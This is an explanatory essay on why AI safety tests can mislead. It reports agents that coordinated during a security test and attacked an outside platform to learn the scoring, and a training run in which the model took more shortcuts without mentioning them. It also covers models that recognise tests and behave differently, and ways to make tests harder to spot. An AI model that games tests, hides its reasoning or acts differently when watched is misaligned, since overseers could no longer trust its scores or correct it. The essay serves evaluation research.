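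*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research reported in August about an incident in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a security test they were supposed to work on separately. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside platform, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

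NIST had to keep its reference answers from participants until they had sent in their results, but the handwriting programs couldn't look for the answers. Testers of capable agents have to protect the questions, the answers and the scoring program from the agents. They also have to review what the agents did, because a high score doesn't show whether an agent solved the problem or found a way round it.

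### Training on the behaviour being measured

A developer that finds a model misbehaving will naturally train it to stop. If the training uses the same signal as the test, the signal can improve while the behaviour doesn't. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, where models often discuss what they are about to do. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

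The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's report. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common during training. If they track the number of shortcuts, a rough calculation shows what happened:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
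| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |

The model discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, while the shortcuts increased by about a quarter, so measuring the problem by discussion would have shown a decline when it had grown. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned at all fell by only about a tenth, which suggests that it also wrote less about those it did mention, or used less obvious words.

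Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to say less. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score.

When NIST improved its digit reader after the First Conference, the score still counted wrong answers, and the system couldn't make a wrong answer look right. In the Google run, the measure depended on what the model did or didn't write down.

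Tests that tempt a model to cheat could have a similar problem. If a developer trains on many such traps, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to recognise traps. Either would lower its cheating rate on new traps of the same kind. Fable 5.2's results in peralice's experiments are what we would expect if it had learned to recognise traps, but they don't establish how Anthropic's training produced them. A better test would use a different kind of situation that the developer has kept out of training.

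### Harmless awareness and realistic tests

Some of this evidence suggests that a model's ability to recognise a test may be less of a concern. Hsu and Arnesen's agents didn't behave significantly differently when told they were being evaluated. A person who notices a camera usually carries on working. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which cheema quotes, allow the model to point out a suspected test as long as it behaves consistently. If a model's behaviour were perfectly consistent, its ability to spot tests would not affect the result.

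A model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test may be trying to please the tester rather than deceive anyone. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered an open OpenAI model towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and towards scheming. Each kind of steering increased the model's evaluation awareness by a similar amount. The motive matters for predicting what the model might do later, but a company that relies on the score will be wrong about real use either way.

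Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's simulations of deployment do this by continuing real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits of the company's standard tests, and the company also monitors models during training and internal use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. These improvements are sensible and would make tests more representative even if no model could recognise them.

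Realistic tasks alone may not prevent a model from recognising a test. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 almost always classified the requests in GDPval, a benchmark based on professional work, as having a practical motive. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they were from a test. Replaying real conversations has limits too. The assistant that began a conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like real use, even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

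Some tests are also hard to disguise because the situations they simulate would be strange in real life. A model rarely has both unguarded access to a company's servers and an obvious reason to misuse it. A simulated network with no staff or ordinary traffic gives a capable agent plenty of clues that it is being tested.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes removing information about particular tests, training environments and oversight methods from the text that models learn from. This might make individual tests harder to recognise, but Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and experiments are still under way. A model could presumably still recognise an artificial situation from its general knowledge of the world.

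Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test instead. Suppose the model in the example, which cheats only on tasks that seem real, took 80 per cent of real tasks for tests, as it does with actual tests. It would then cheat on 1 per cent of tasks in both settings, so the test would accurately measure how often it cheats in real use, and it would cheat less there. But this could backfire with models like those Hsu and Arnesen studied, which behaved worse in tests than in real use.

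Test awareness is probably harmless for many models on many tasks, but the results for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 show that a developer can't assume this will hold from one version to the next. For its most important tests, a developer could run the same tasks under several descriptions and publish both the difference in behaviour and the less reassuring result. After release, it could compare the forecast with the model's actual behaviour. That would be too late for the release decision, but it would show how far to trust the same test next time.
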